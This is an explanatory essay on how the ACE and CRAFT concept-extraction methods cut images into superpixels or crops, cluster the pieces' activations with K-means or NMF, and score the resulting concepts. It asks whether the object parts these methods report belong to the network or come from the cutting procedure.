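# How cutting images into segments and crops shapes the concepts found in neural networks

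## What concept extraction does and why objects come out in pieces

Concept extraction is a family of methods for explaining image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a picture to a class such as "police van" or "English springer". Each method takes pictures of one class and returns a short list of visual concepts that the network's answer seems to depend on. It illustrates each concept with fragments of those pictures, and nobody labels the concepts in advance.

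One of the earliest concept extraction methods is ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) applied it to Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet's thousand image classes, and concluded that "the network classifies police vans using the van's tire and the police logo". Asphalt came out as unimportant, although it appears in almost every photograph of a police van. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor of the same name, which returned eyes, nose and fluffy ears for the English springer, a kind of spaniel.

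Neither list contains a van or a dog. The network may really handle a springer as eyes, a nose and ears. But both methods also cut the photographs into fragments before the network processes them, which probably affects the outcome. It is therefore unclear what a reader can conclude about the network from such a list.

Other objects besides vans and spaniels also come out in pieces. ACE split the carousel into lights, poles and seats, and rated the lights as more important than the seats. CRAFT's concepts for the garbage truck include a dumpster and a truck door. But some concepts aren't parts of the object. For basketball, ACE's most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them.

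### Activations and concept vectors

The classifiers in these studies are convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer below, producing a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called the activation, at each position. ResNet-50, another common ImageNet classifier, turns an image 224 pixels wide into a final grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. From these it computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer.

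Each of the 49 positions draws on an area of the image much larger than its own small square, called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a rule for calculating the size of this area by working backwards from the last layer. If a final position depends on *r* neighbouring positions in one layer, and the filters that produced them are *k* wide and move *s* positions at a time, then it depends on *s* × *r* + (*k* − *s*) positions in the layer below. With two layers of filters three wide, moving two at a time, a single final position depends on 3 positions in the middle layer and on 7 pixels of the input.

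The receptive field grows across the layers to a width of 483 pixels in ResNet-50 and 1,311 in Inception-V3, wider than the images these networks normally receive. A late activation can therefore draw on the whole image, though not evenly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that pixel influence follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre, and that the area with real influence is only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. An activation over the tyre may still carry some information about the van around it if the van is in the input image.

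Many networks then average the activations over all positions, a step called global average pooling. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed it as a replacement for the large final layers of earlier classifiers. In ResNet-50, it reduces 49 lists of 2,048 numbers to a single list of 2,048. Averaging discards position, so an ear in the top left corner and the same ear in the bottom right give roughly the same result. It also blends everything in view, so a picture of an ear against grass gives a mixture of ear and grass.

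An activation is a list of numbers, so it is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and researchers can look for meaningful directions in that space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, did this with labelled examples. To find a direction for stripes, they would collect pictures of striped things and random other pictures, record the activations for both sets, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector for stripes. This method requires someone to choose the concept in advance. Concept extraction looks for such vectors without labels. A concept vector is then whatever direction or cluster centre the method finds for one concept, and the full set is the dictionary.

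### The four steps

ACE and CRAFT differ in many details but follow the same sequence.

1. Cut images of one class into pieces. ACE uses superpixels, connected groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, and CRAFT uses rectangular crops.
2. Bring each piece to the network's input size, pass it through the network on its own, as if it were a complete picture, and record the activation at a chosen layer.
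3. Group the activations, so that pieces which produce similar responses count as examples of one concept.
4. Score how much each concept matters to the class.

ACE groups activations with K-means. The user picks a number K, and the algorithm places K centres, assigns every activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. In a toy layer with only three numbers per activation, a piece of a police van photograph showing a tyre might give (4, 0, 2), one showing a logo (0, 3, 1), and one showing both (2, 3, 2). With K = 2, the mixed piece joins the logo, because its squared distance to the logo is 5 and to the tyre 13. The logo's centre shifts to (1, 3, 1.5), and K-means cannot record that one of the group's members also shows a tyre. With K = 3, the mixed piece becomes a separate concept.

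CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which searches for a few concept vectors whose weighted sums come as close as possible to the recorded activations. Neither the vectors nor the weights can contain negative numbers. With two concepts, NMF can return (2, 0, 1) for the tyre and (0, 3, 1) for the logo from the same three pieces. The tyre piece is then twice the tyre vector, the logo piece equals the logo vector, and the mixed piece is the sum of the two vectors. With only one concept, NMF would have to return some blend of tyre and logo.

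NMF minimises ‖A − UWᵀ‖² with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0, where each row of A is the activation of one piece, W holds the concept vectors and U holds the weights. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that K-means solves the same problem under the stricter condition that each row of U contains a single one and zeros elsewhere. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the various unsupervised methods as differing only in their constraints. None of these constraints refers to objects, and the formula doesn't include which tyre and which logo came from the same van.

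ACE scores concepts with TCAV, devised by Kim and colleagues. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activation moved slightly in the direction of the concept vector. CRAFT scores concepts by Sobol importance. It multiplies the concepts' weights by random factors between zero and one, then measures what share of the resulting variation in the network's output involves a given concept, alone or in combination with others.

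Fel and colleagues wanted a reliable score because, as the CRAFT paper notes, concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses to classify. A score helps with that problem, but it does much less to show whether an object was in pieces to begin with. TCAV depends only on whether the concept vector points broadly the same way as the direction in which the class score increases. In the toy example, suppose the score for "police van" increases along (1, 1, 1). The tyre and logo vectors both pass, with positive dot products of 3 and 4, but so does the undivided vector (2, 3, 2), which combines tyre and logo, with 7. A list with two concepts and a list with one would therefore both pass for the same network, and a high score for "tyre" is no reason to prefer either list.

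### Three meanings of "part"

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "part", which stands for three different things in this literature.

In ordinary use, a part belongs to an object in the world, so a tyre is part of a van whether or not anyone photographs it. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) uses the word in this sense when it lists "part objects", such as a head or a leg, as one category of concept alongside whole objects, materials, textures and colours. People decide what counts as a part, usually by outlining parts in photographs.

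A part can also be a group of pixels from the input. The cutting step produces these groups without using information about objects such as tyres, so a crop may contain half a tyre and some road. A superpixel may follow the edge of a logo or merge the logo with white paintwork.

A part can also be a distinct direction in activation space, one that varies separately from the others. This is the sense that matters for a claim about the network. Kim and colleagues describe a model's internal state as one vector space and human concepts as another, with an explanation as a mapping between the two. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates a concept, defined as a property of the input, from its representation inside the network, which may or may not match it.

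In practice, something can fit one of the three senses without fitting the others. A jersey is a piece of the input and, by ACE's account, a cluster in activation space, but it is not part of a basketball. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) found concepts in their own networks that human part outlines fail to capture. One responded to the blaze on a dog's face, which is finer than any part the annotators had marked, and another to the masts of ships, which nobody had marked. ACE also returned three separate concepts for the surface of the ocean (wavy, calm and shiny), all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether the three belong together as one "ocean" concept. This is the same puzzle as the springer's ears, except that no object parts are involved.

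An explanation can shift unnoticed from describing image crops to describing how a network reasons. In the springer example, CRAFT cuts out crops, some of which show mostly ear. NMF finds a vector on which those crops have large weights, and someone looks at the crops and names the vector "fluffy ears". The next step is to say that the network recognises springers by their ears. Each step is natural, but the conclusion assumes that the network, given a whole dog, represents the ears separately from the rest of the head, which the earlier steps did not show.

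CRAFT doesn't produce a concept for the whole object when it is applied to whole photographs either. Once the dictionary is complete, the method can describe an uncut image by finding the non-negative weights on the existing concept vectors that best rebuild the image's activation. A complete springer is then described as a certain amount of eye, nose and ear, because the dictionary contains only vectors learned from crops.

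### What might be dividing the object

The network itself may divide objects into parts. A classifier with a thousand classes benefits from directions that several classes share. Wheels help to identify vans, buses and bicycles, and a network that represented each vehicle only as a whole would have to learn about wheels again each time. If so, extraction finds a division that training had already produced, and cutting up the images is a convenient way to expose it. The same parts should then appear when researchers change the size of the pieces or stop cutting the images.

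Another possibility is that cutting up the images causes objects to come out in pieces. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, object that superpixels and random crops both ignore where the network's activity is concentrated, and that the methods can end up "fragmenting concepts the network recognizes as a whole". Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also list the restriction to small patches or object parts among the assumptions that keep such methods from explaining the concepts a model really uses. If they are right, larger pieces should give larger concepts, and at some size the whole dog should appear as one concept.

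The division may also happen later, when the method groups the pieces into concepts. Bianchi and colleagues point out that NMF does not keep its earlier concept vectors when the user asks for more, so changing the number can produce completely different ones. Fel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that NMF inherently favours parts. One can test for this by holding the network and the pieces fixed and changing only the method or the number of concepts. If the ears then merge with the nose, or split into left and right, the original division was at least partly a product of the settings.

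More than one of these answers could apply to the same list of concepts. Suppose a network represents wheels separately from bodywork because wheels appear in so many classes. Crops too small to hold the side of a van split the bodywork into door and bonnet, and asking for one more concept splits the doors into white and blue. The user sees wheel, bonnet, white door and blue door listed in the same format and cannot tell which of them the network itself had separated.

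## How ACE and CRAFT cut images

ACE limits the size of a concept example through the number of superpixels the user requests per image, and CRAFT limits it through the width of the crop. The user chooses these settings before the network processes any images, and neither depends on the network under study or on how large the object appears in the photograph.

### Superpixels in ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using 50 random training images from each. They found that 50 were enough, possibly because the concepts of a class often appear in its images. TCAV also needs only 10 to 20 examples of a concept to score it.

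Ideally, according to Ghorbani and colleagues, a person would pick out only the meaningful regions of each image. A semantic segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category such as "road" or "person", could automate this. But such networks need more computation, and most can't divide the same image both coarsely and finely. The researchers used superpixels instead, and accepted that some segments would be meaningless or would cover several objects and textures at once.

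*A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation* (2024) covers 59 superpixel algorithms. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several and chose SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) for its speed and performance. SLIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

SLIC is K-means applied to pixels, so ACE uses K-means twice, once to form the pieces and again to group their activations. SLIC represents each pixel as five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. The colour numbers come from CIELAB, a colour space with axes for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. *gSLICr* (2015) explains that SLIC uses CIELAB because small colour differences of equal distance in it look about equally large to people.

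The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. The user requests *k* superpixels. In an image of *N* pixels, SLIC places the centres on a square grid with a spacing of *S* = √(*N*/*k*) pixels, and shifts them slightly to keep them off edges.
2. It measures the distance from each centre to the pixels in a window 2*S* wide and 2*S* high around it, and assigns each pixel to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and returns to step 2 until the centres barely move.
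4. It joins stray pixels to a nearby superpixel, so that every superpixel is one connected region.

The distance in step 2 combines colour and position. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) gives it as

*D* = √(*d*c² + (*d*s/*S*)² *m*²)

where *d*c is the difference in colour, *d*s is the distance in pixels, and *m* is a constant that the user sets. *Power-SLIC* (2020) gives 10 as the default for *m*. At higher values the superpixels become more regular and follow the grid more than the contours in the image, as *Exploring and Exploiting Diversity for Image Segmentation* (2017) illustrates.

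Suppose a police van fills much of an image 299 pixels wide, the input size of Inception-V3, and the user asks for 15 superpixels. The grid spacing is then about 77 pixels. A white pixel on the van's door lies 60 pixels from a centre on the same door and 20 pixels from a centre on the black tyre. If its colour differs from the door centre by 2 and from the tyre centre by 70, the combined distances in colour and position are about 8 and 70, and the pixel joins the door. If the tyre were instead a slightly shaded stretch of bodywork whose colour differed by only 5, the combined distance to this closer centre would be about 5.6, and the pixel would join the bodywork.

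SLIC therefore cuts an object where the colour changes sharply, often at the edge of a part such as a tyre. It also cuts through areas of even colour that are larger than the grid allows, and those cuts need not match any part. For example, it would cut a white van with no visible joins into several white pieces.

The search window also sets a maximum size. In the algorithm described above, a superpixel can't extend further than *S* from its centre in any direction, so it covers at most 4*S*² pixels before the stray pixels join it. With 15 superpixels, that is 27% of the image. A wider search window would raise this limit, but the average size would stay the same.

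### How large ACE's pieces are

Ghorbani and colleagues requested 15, 50 and 80 superpixels for each image to capture whole objects, object parts and textures. The paper doesn't report how large the resulting segments are, but dividing the image area by the number requested gives averages of about 1/15, 1/50 and 1/80 of the image.

| Segments per image | Average share of the image | Average width in a 299-pixel image | Average-sized pieces in an object filling half the frame | Segments from 50 images |
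|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.7% | 77 pixels | 7.5 | 750 |
| 50 | 2% | 42 pixels | 25 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 1.25% | 33 pixels | 40 | 4,000 |

Even at the coarsest level, an object that fills half the frame would be split into seven or eight segments on average, and with the window described above it could never be split into fewer than two. A whole object fits into one segment only if it is small in the picture and fairly even in colour, as a basketball might be in a wide shot of a court. A spaniel photographed from close up will be split, probably into more pieces if its coat is brown and white.

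This casts doubt on the claim that three levels are enough to cover textures, parts and objects. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the range of ACE's concepts with a blue colour, asphalt, a car window and a human face. The window and the face are coarser than the asphalt, but they are still parts. For future work, Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning the segmentation to each class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street. That would help with large objects only if the user could ask for far fewer than 15 segments.

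ACE's three levels together produce up to 145 segments per image and 7,250 per class. Only 750 of those 7,250 come from the coarsest level, so when ACE groups the segments, the smaller ones from the two finer levels have most of the influence on where the cluster centres end up.

### Resizing and grouping the segments

Inception-V3 takes rectangular images of a standard size, so ACE has to convert each superpixel, which is an irregular patch. Ghorbani and colleagues write in the main text that they stretch each segment to the input size without keeping its proportions, and in the appendix that they pad it with a grey value of 117.5, the default zero value for Inception-V3. The two descriptions are consistent if ACE cuts out the rectangle around a segment, fills everything outside the segment with grey, and stretches the result.

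Enlargement makes a square segment of average area √*k* times wider, which is 3.9 times at the coarsest level, 7.1 at the middle level and 8.9 at the finest. It also changes the shape of long, thin segments. A carousel pole 10 pixels wide and 100 pixels high would become about 30 times wider but only three times taller. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and proportion.

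Enlarging every piece to the same size also removes most of the information about how large it was in the photograph. This has some advantages. For example, ACE put two car windows into the same concept although one was twice as big as the other. But the network also receives a tyre as large as a whole van would normally be.

For each enlarged segment, ACE records the activation at a late layer called "mixed_8". Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers by how well the distances between activations reflected visual similarity. Earlier layers were better for colours and textures and later ones for objects, and "mixed_8" offered the best compromise. The zebra example on ACE's code page instead runs GoogLeNet, an older relative of Inception-V3, and takes activations from a layer called "mixed4c", so it probably won't reproduce the concepts in the paper, even with the same photographs.

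Next, K-means sorts the activations into 25 clusters, which would hold 290 segments each on average. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried DBSCAN and affinity propagation, which don't require the user to set the number of clusters. Affinity propagation typically produced between 30 and 70 clusters, and a second clustering step had to merge some of them. K-means with 25 clusters gave the results they considered best.

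ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre. That is at most 1,000 of the 7,250, so at least 86% of the segments are left out of the final concepts. Fel and colleagues mention this loss of information as a possible concern. The loss is probably uneven. A segment showing a tyre, a bumper and some road is likely to lie between several centres, so ACE will tend to discard it before a segment that shows only a tyre. If so, trimming makes the concepts look purer and more like single object parts than the segments ACE started with.

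Some clusters then disappear entirely. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted to remove clusters that come from only one or a few images, such as the grass in a single police van photograph, and clusters with very few members. With 50 images, a cluster survives if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its segments come from more than 25 images;
- its segments come from at least 13 images, and it has more than 50 members;
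- it has more than 100 members.

Clusters can meet the second and third conditions only if ACE counts their members before trimming each cluster to 40. Otherwise, every concept would have to appear in more than half of the images.

Even with the more generous reading, the rules favour things that can appear many times in one picture. A whole object contributes at most three segments per image, one at each level, while a stretch of asphalt can contribute dozens. A cluster of whole objects could still be kept if it appeared in enough different images, but a texture can be kept with fewer images because each one supplies more segments.

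The surviving clusters are ACE's concepts, and TCAV then scores them.

### Crops in CRAFT

CRAFT begins with the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies. If the network mistakes an astronaut for a shovel, that image goes in the shovel set. Fel and colleagues argue that the aim is to understand the model, not how people labelled the images, and that using only correctly classified images could hide biases and failures. On the page for their CRAFT software package, they recommend at least 500 images, ten times as many as ACE used. *FACE* (2025), a later method that adopts CRAFT's cropping, instead uses only correctly classified images, at least 1,000 per class.

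CRAFT takes square crops from each image and enlarges them to the network's input size. Fel and colleagues preferred crops to superpixels because padding superpixels with grey can introduce artefacts. They also point out that current models commonly train on image crops, so enlarged crops should resemble their training inputs.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, give another reason for cropping. They use CRAFT's extraction procedure to compare pairs of networks. A photograph usually contains several visual concepts, while a small patch is more likely to contain just one, so cropping makes the results easier to interpret. Because they chose small patches partly to separate things that appear together in the photograph, it would be odd to treat that separation as a discovery about the network.

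Xplique, a software library of explanation methods, includes a version of CRAFT. In its documentation, Fel and colleagues set the default crop width to 64 pixels and the default number of concepts to 20, but their worked example uses 80 pixels and 10 concepts. The separate CRAFT package has an example with 64 pixels and 10 concepts. The experiments for the CRAFT paper used 25 concepts.

On an image 224 pixels wide, a 64-pixel crop covers 8.2% of the area, and CRAFT enlarges it 3.5 times in each dimension. An 80-pixel crop covers 12.8% and is enlarged 2.8 times. If a dog fills half the frame, a 64-pixel crop can show at most about a sixth of it. This limit is slightly higher than the average for ACE's coarsest segments, but neither method gives the network a large object in one piece.

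### Whether the crops are random

Fel and colleagues describe the crops as "random", as does *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) in its account of CRAFT. Whether the crops vary randomly in size or come from a regular grid of fixed-size squares affects how large the concepts can be. Some randomly sized crops would contain a whole dog, but none of the grid squares would, however many images the user adds.

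The crop counts suggest that CRAFT takes its crops on a grid. Poeta (2024), in *Lab 5 Concept-based Explainable AI*, a university exercise, ran Xplique's version of CRAFT on 300 pictures of rabbits, each 256 pixels wide, with 80-pixel crops. This produced 2,700 crops, or nine per image. Kondapaneni and colleagues cut each 224-pixel image into 16 evenly spaced crops of 64 pixels. *FACE* describes the same step as sliding a window across the image by a fixed distance at a time.

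Nine crops make a three-by-three grid, and 16 make a four-by-four grid. Four 64-pixel crops have to overlap to fit across a 224-pixel image, because side by side they would need 256 pixels. If both programs start in one corner, move the window by the same fraction of its width each time, and stop when the next crop would not fit, then each step is between 73% and 83% of the crop width. 64-pixel crops fit four across a 224-pixel image only if the step is between 63% and 83%, and 80-pixel crops fit three across a 256-pixel image only if it is between 73% and 110%.

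A step of 80% of the crop's width gives exactly the right counts. The window would move 51 pixels at a time for a 64-pixel crop and 64 pixels for an 80-pixel crop. Neighbouring crops would share about a fifth of their width, so a small detail such as a dog's eye could appear in two crops, or in four where the corners overlap.

By the same calculation, the crops would also miss part of the picture at the edges. Three 80-pixel crops with a step of 64 pixels span 208 of the 256 pixels in each direction, so about a third of each rabbit picture would never enter a crop. Even without overlap, three crops would span only 240 pixels and miss 12% of the picture. With 64-pixel crops on a 224-pixel image, the grid leaves out only a strip 7 pixels wide along two sides.

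### From crops to concepts

In Poeta's exercise, ResNet-50 produced one pooled list of 2,048 numbers for each of the 2,700 crops. These lists are the rows of **A**, from which CRAFT uses NMF to obtain the weights **U** and the concept vectors **W**. Poeta asked for 10 concepts, so **U** had 2,700 rows of 10 weights and **W** held 10 vectors of 2,048 numbers. Together, **U** and **W** summarised the roughly 5.5 million numbers in **A** with fewer than 48,000.

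Finding the best pair of matrices is impractical for data of this size. Programs usually alternate between improving **U** with **W** fixed and improving **W** with **U** fixed, because each step is much easier than solving for both matrices at once. The process ends when neither step can improve the solution, although a better one may exist.

NMF can divide a crop between concepts, so CRAFT doesn't need to discard mixed crops as outliers. CRAFT illustrates each concept with the crops that have the largest weights on it. Fel and colleagues interpreted the concepts for the chain saw class as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

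To describe an uncut image with the dictionary **W** it built from crops, CRAFT solves a non-negative least squares problem. It keeps **W** fixed and finds the weights *u* ≥ 0 that minimise ½ ‖*g*(*x*) − *u***W**ᵀ‖², where *g*(*x*) is the activation of the whole image.

The toy layer with three numbers per activation shows how this can affect a whole object. The vectors for the tyre and the logo were (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A whole van that produced (2, 3, 2) would be reconstructed exactly, with a weight of 1 on each vector. But suppose the third number also responds to the boxy outline of a complete van, which no crop is large enough to show, and the whole image produces (2, 3, 6.9). The best available weights are now 1.9 for the tyre and 1.4 for the logo, which give (3.8, 4.2, 3.3) instead of (2, 3, 6.9).

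The weight for the tyre has nearly doubled, although the van's tyre hasn't changed. Part of the response to the outline has gone into the weights for the tyre and the logo, and the rest is missing from the reconstruction. Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that the van consisted of a strong tyre and a fairly strong logo. The size of the reconstruction error would be a warning, but the list of concepts doesn't include it.

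The same difficulty affects one of the main examples in the CRAFT paper, a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. CRAFT's two most influential concepts for this picture were dirt and ski pants. People often wear ski pants when they clear snow. Fel and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had identified these concepts in the photograph, which is a plausible explanation of the error. However, if the shovel dictionary has no vector for a spacesuit, CRAFT has to leave out the network's response to the suit or describe it with the vectors it has, and ski pants may only be the nearest match.

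CRAFT makes a heatmap of where each concept appears in a whole image by calculating how the concept's weight would change with each pixel. The weights come from an optimisation rather than a direct formula, so Fel and colleagues used implicit differentiation to calculate these changes. A heatmap can locate the ski pants concept on the astronaut's legs, but it can only show concepts already in the dictionary.

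### Splitting a concept again

Fel and colleagues added a recursive step because the concepts depend on the layer the user chooses. Towards the end of a classifier, the activations of images from the same class move closer together, a tendency known as neural collapse. Different concepts can then blend into one, and the crops that illustrate it may seem to have little in common. Fel and colleagues propose separating the blended concepts by going back to an earlier layer.

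For a concept that is hard to understand, CRAFT selects the crops whose weight on it is above the 90th percentile. In Poeta's exercise, that would be the top 270 of the 2,700 crops. CRAFT passes these crops through the network again, records their activations at the earlier layer, and applies NMF to them. The resulting vectors are sub-concepts of the original concept. The user can repeat the process at still earlier layers to build a hierarchy of concepts.

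The recursive step extends this hierarchy by sorting existing crops into narrower groups. For example, it might separate brown ears from white ears. It doesn't join neighbouring crops or take larger ones, so it can't combine ears, eyes and nose into a head if the cutting has already separated them.

The reason for adding the step also makes it harder to say how the network itself divides an object. If concepts that are distinct in an earlier layer blend in a later one, the network may represent an object as several things in the earlier layer and as fewer in the later one. A claim that the network separates ears from noses would then need to specify the layer.

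Fel and colleagues recruited 73 volunteers to test whether the sub-concepts made sense to people. Thirty-six worked in machine learning and 37 had no expertise in it. In the first task, participants looked at five crops from the same class, four from one concept and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. Everyone completed 15 trials with ordinary concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

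The experts found the intruder in 70.19% of the trials with concepts and 74.81% of those with sub-concepts. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The laypeople found it in 61.08% and 67.03%, a difference just within the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.043). In both groups, sub-concepts led to less than one extra correct answer per 15 trials.

The second task produced a clearer result. Participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fitted better. Each participant made 15 choices. Experts chose the sub-concept 76.1% of the time and laypeople 74.95%, both far above the 50% expected from guessing (p < 0.001).

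This is good evidence that people find the smaller groups more uniform, but much weaker evidence about the network, because a narrow group of similar pictures will usually seem a better match than the broad group it came from. A program that sorted the same crops by colour alone might well pass this test too. Participants also could not choose a larger piece of the image, so the study can't show whether they would have found a whole dog more meaningful than an ear.

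### The two procedures compared

ACE and CRAFT produce pieces of very different shapes and treat mixed pieces differently, but the largest pieces they typically give the network are similar in size. The table uses ACE's published settings and, for CRAFT, 64-pixel crops of a 224-pixel image. The overlap assumes a step of 80% of the crop's width.

| | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Irregular, partly following changes in colour | Square |
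| Average size | 6.7%, 2% or 1.25% of the image | 8.2% of the image |
| Pieces per image | Up to 145 | 16 |
| Overlap | None within a level, but all three levels cover the same image | Neighbours share about a fifth of their width |
| Padding | Grey around the segment | None |
| Enlargement | About 3.9, 7.1 or 8.9 times for a square segment of average area; other shapes become distorted | 3.5 times, with proportions kept |
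| Several concepts in one piece | A segment may show several things, but K-means assigns it to one concept | NMF can give a crop weights on several concepts |

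## The view that the parts belong to the network

One argument for taking the parts at face value is that cutting the images only supplies candidate fragments, and which of them are grouped together depends on how the network responds to each one. If the network did not distinguish wheels from doors, the method would put both in a single group.

CRAFT's results for the chain saw fit this account. The engine and the blade touch, so some crops must show a bit of each, but Fel and colleagues obtained a separate concept for each part. They applied NMF only to the activations, so the distinction must be present there. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly describe the network in ACE as a substitute for a person who would sort the segments by eye.

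### Whether the groups make sense to people

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts with an intruder task, in which people had to pick the one image out of six that did not belong. After four practice questions, 30 participants answered 15 questions made from ACE's concepts and 15 made from hand-labelled concepts. They found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

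In another questionnaire, 30 participants saw four segments from one ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful group. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time, and then described it in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word for that concept or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the descriptions.

Nineteen participants in this questionnaire called one concept "human" or "person", and eight called it "face" or "head", although they had all looked at the same segments. Whether a concept counts as a part or a whole therefore depends partly on who names it.

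The high scores are an achievement, because K-means returns 25 clusters from any large set of activations, whether or not they are coherent. But the participants judged only pictures, and a group of tyres would look just as coherent to them if the network also had a concept for the whole van. ACE also trims the clusters, which makes an intruder easier to spot.

### Whether the groups matter to the network

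To test whether the concepts affect the network's answer, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes. They cut up each image as before, matched every segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled, and then added or removed concepts in order of TCAV score.

Adding only the five most important concepts brought accuracy "within 80% of the original", which presumably means about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

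The researchers also made 100 images per class by placing examples of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. Inception-V3 correctly classified more than 80% of these stitched images for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among a thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

The stitched images are the best evidence in the ACE paper for the view that the parts belong to the network. None contained a correctly assembled object, yet the network often recognised the class. However, the successes that Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate include zebra skin, king snake patterns and basketball jerseys. Stripes and scales look much the same wherever they are, so scattering them removes little information. Scattering the parts of a carousel or a van might remove more. For somewhat under half of the classes, the network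 recognised at most 40% of the stitched images.

Neither experiment rules out that the network also has a concept of the whole object. Taking the tyres, windows and logo out of a photograph also removes most of the van, so any response to the complete vehicle would probably disappear too. The stitched images show that a few concepts can be enough for the right answer, but a network that recognises a zebra from loose patches of stripes could still respond to a zebra's shape when the image contains one.

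### Part detectors in uncut photographs

Before ACE, researchers had already found parts in networks without cutting up any images. They looked at single units, meaning individual filters and the numbers these produce at each position. *Network Dissection* (2017) matched units to visual concepts that people had labelled, and used this method to compare the layers of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. Colours and textures dominated the lower layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth layer.

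In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) counted the parts that emerged in a version of AlexNet further trained for object detection. They used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around 105 kinds of part. To make the parts easier to detect, the researchers used regression to adjust each filter's response to fit the shape of the part, and an algorithm to search for the best combination of filters for each part. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts emerged. These tended to be large or typical of their object, such as a torso, a head or a wheel.

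The researchers then asked people to look at the images that activated each filter most strongly. On average, 7% of the filters responded consistently to a part of a given object class. About another 10% responded consistently to something else, such as a colour, a fragment of a part or several parts together, and most did not respond consistently to anything. But among the roughly nine filters per class that contributed most to identifying the object, 40% responded to parts. This could explain why methods that rank concepts by importance, such as ACE, rank so many parts highly.

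Some units also match whole objects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They marked the image positions where each unit's activation was in its top 1%, and measured how much these positions overlapped with the regions that a segmentation network had assigned to 1,825 concepts. In the last convolutional layer, units matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Two layers earlier, they matched 28 objects and 25 parts.

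The network was never given labels for any of these objects, but one unit responded to aeroplanes so reliably that a threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the others with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When Bau and colleagues switched off the four units that mattered most for ski resorts, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Those four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

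In a sense, these objects are the parts of a scene. A house belongs to a ski resort much as a wheel belongs to a van, so a scene classifier may have learned units for houses for the same reason that an object classifier learns units for wheels. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found fewer object parts in a network trained on scenes, which is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, the network divides images at a level that depends on its training task, as defenders of this view would expect. But in VGG-16, the layers with part detectors had at least as many object detectors, so finding a unit for wheels in a network does not suggest that it lacks units for vans.

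### Classifiers that use only small patches

Some networks can't represent a large object as a whole. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced many of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which limited the receptive field at each final position to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. These networks, called BagNets, calculate the evidence for each class separately at every position and average it over the image. Because they ignore where each patch was, an image of five unconnected wheels would give stronger evidence for a bicycle than an image of a bicycle.

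BagNets classify images surprisingly well. With patches 33 pixels wide, which cover about 2% of a 224-pixel image, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. The most useful patches often showed small details. For the tench, a large fish, they showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to pose for photos holding their catch.

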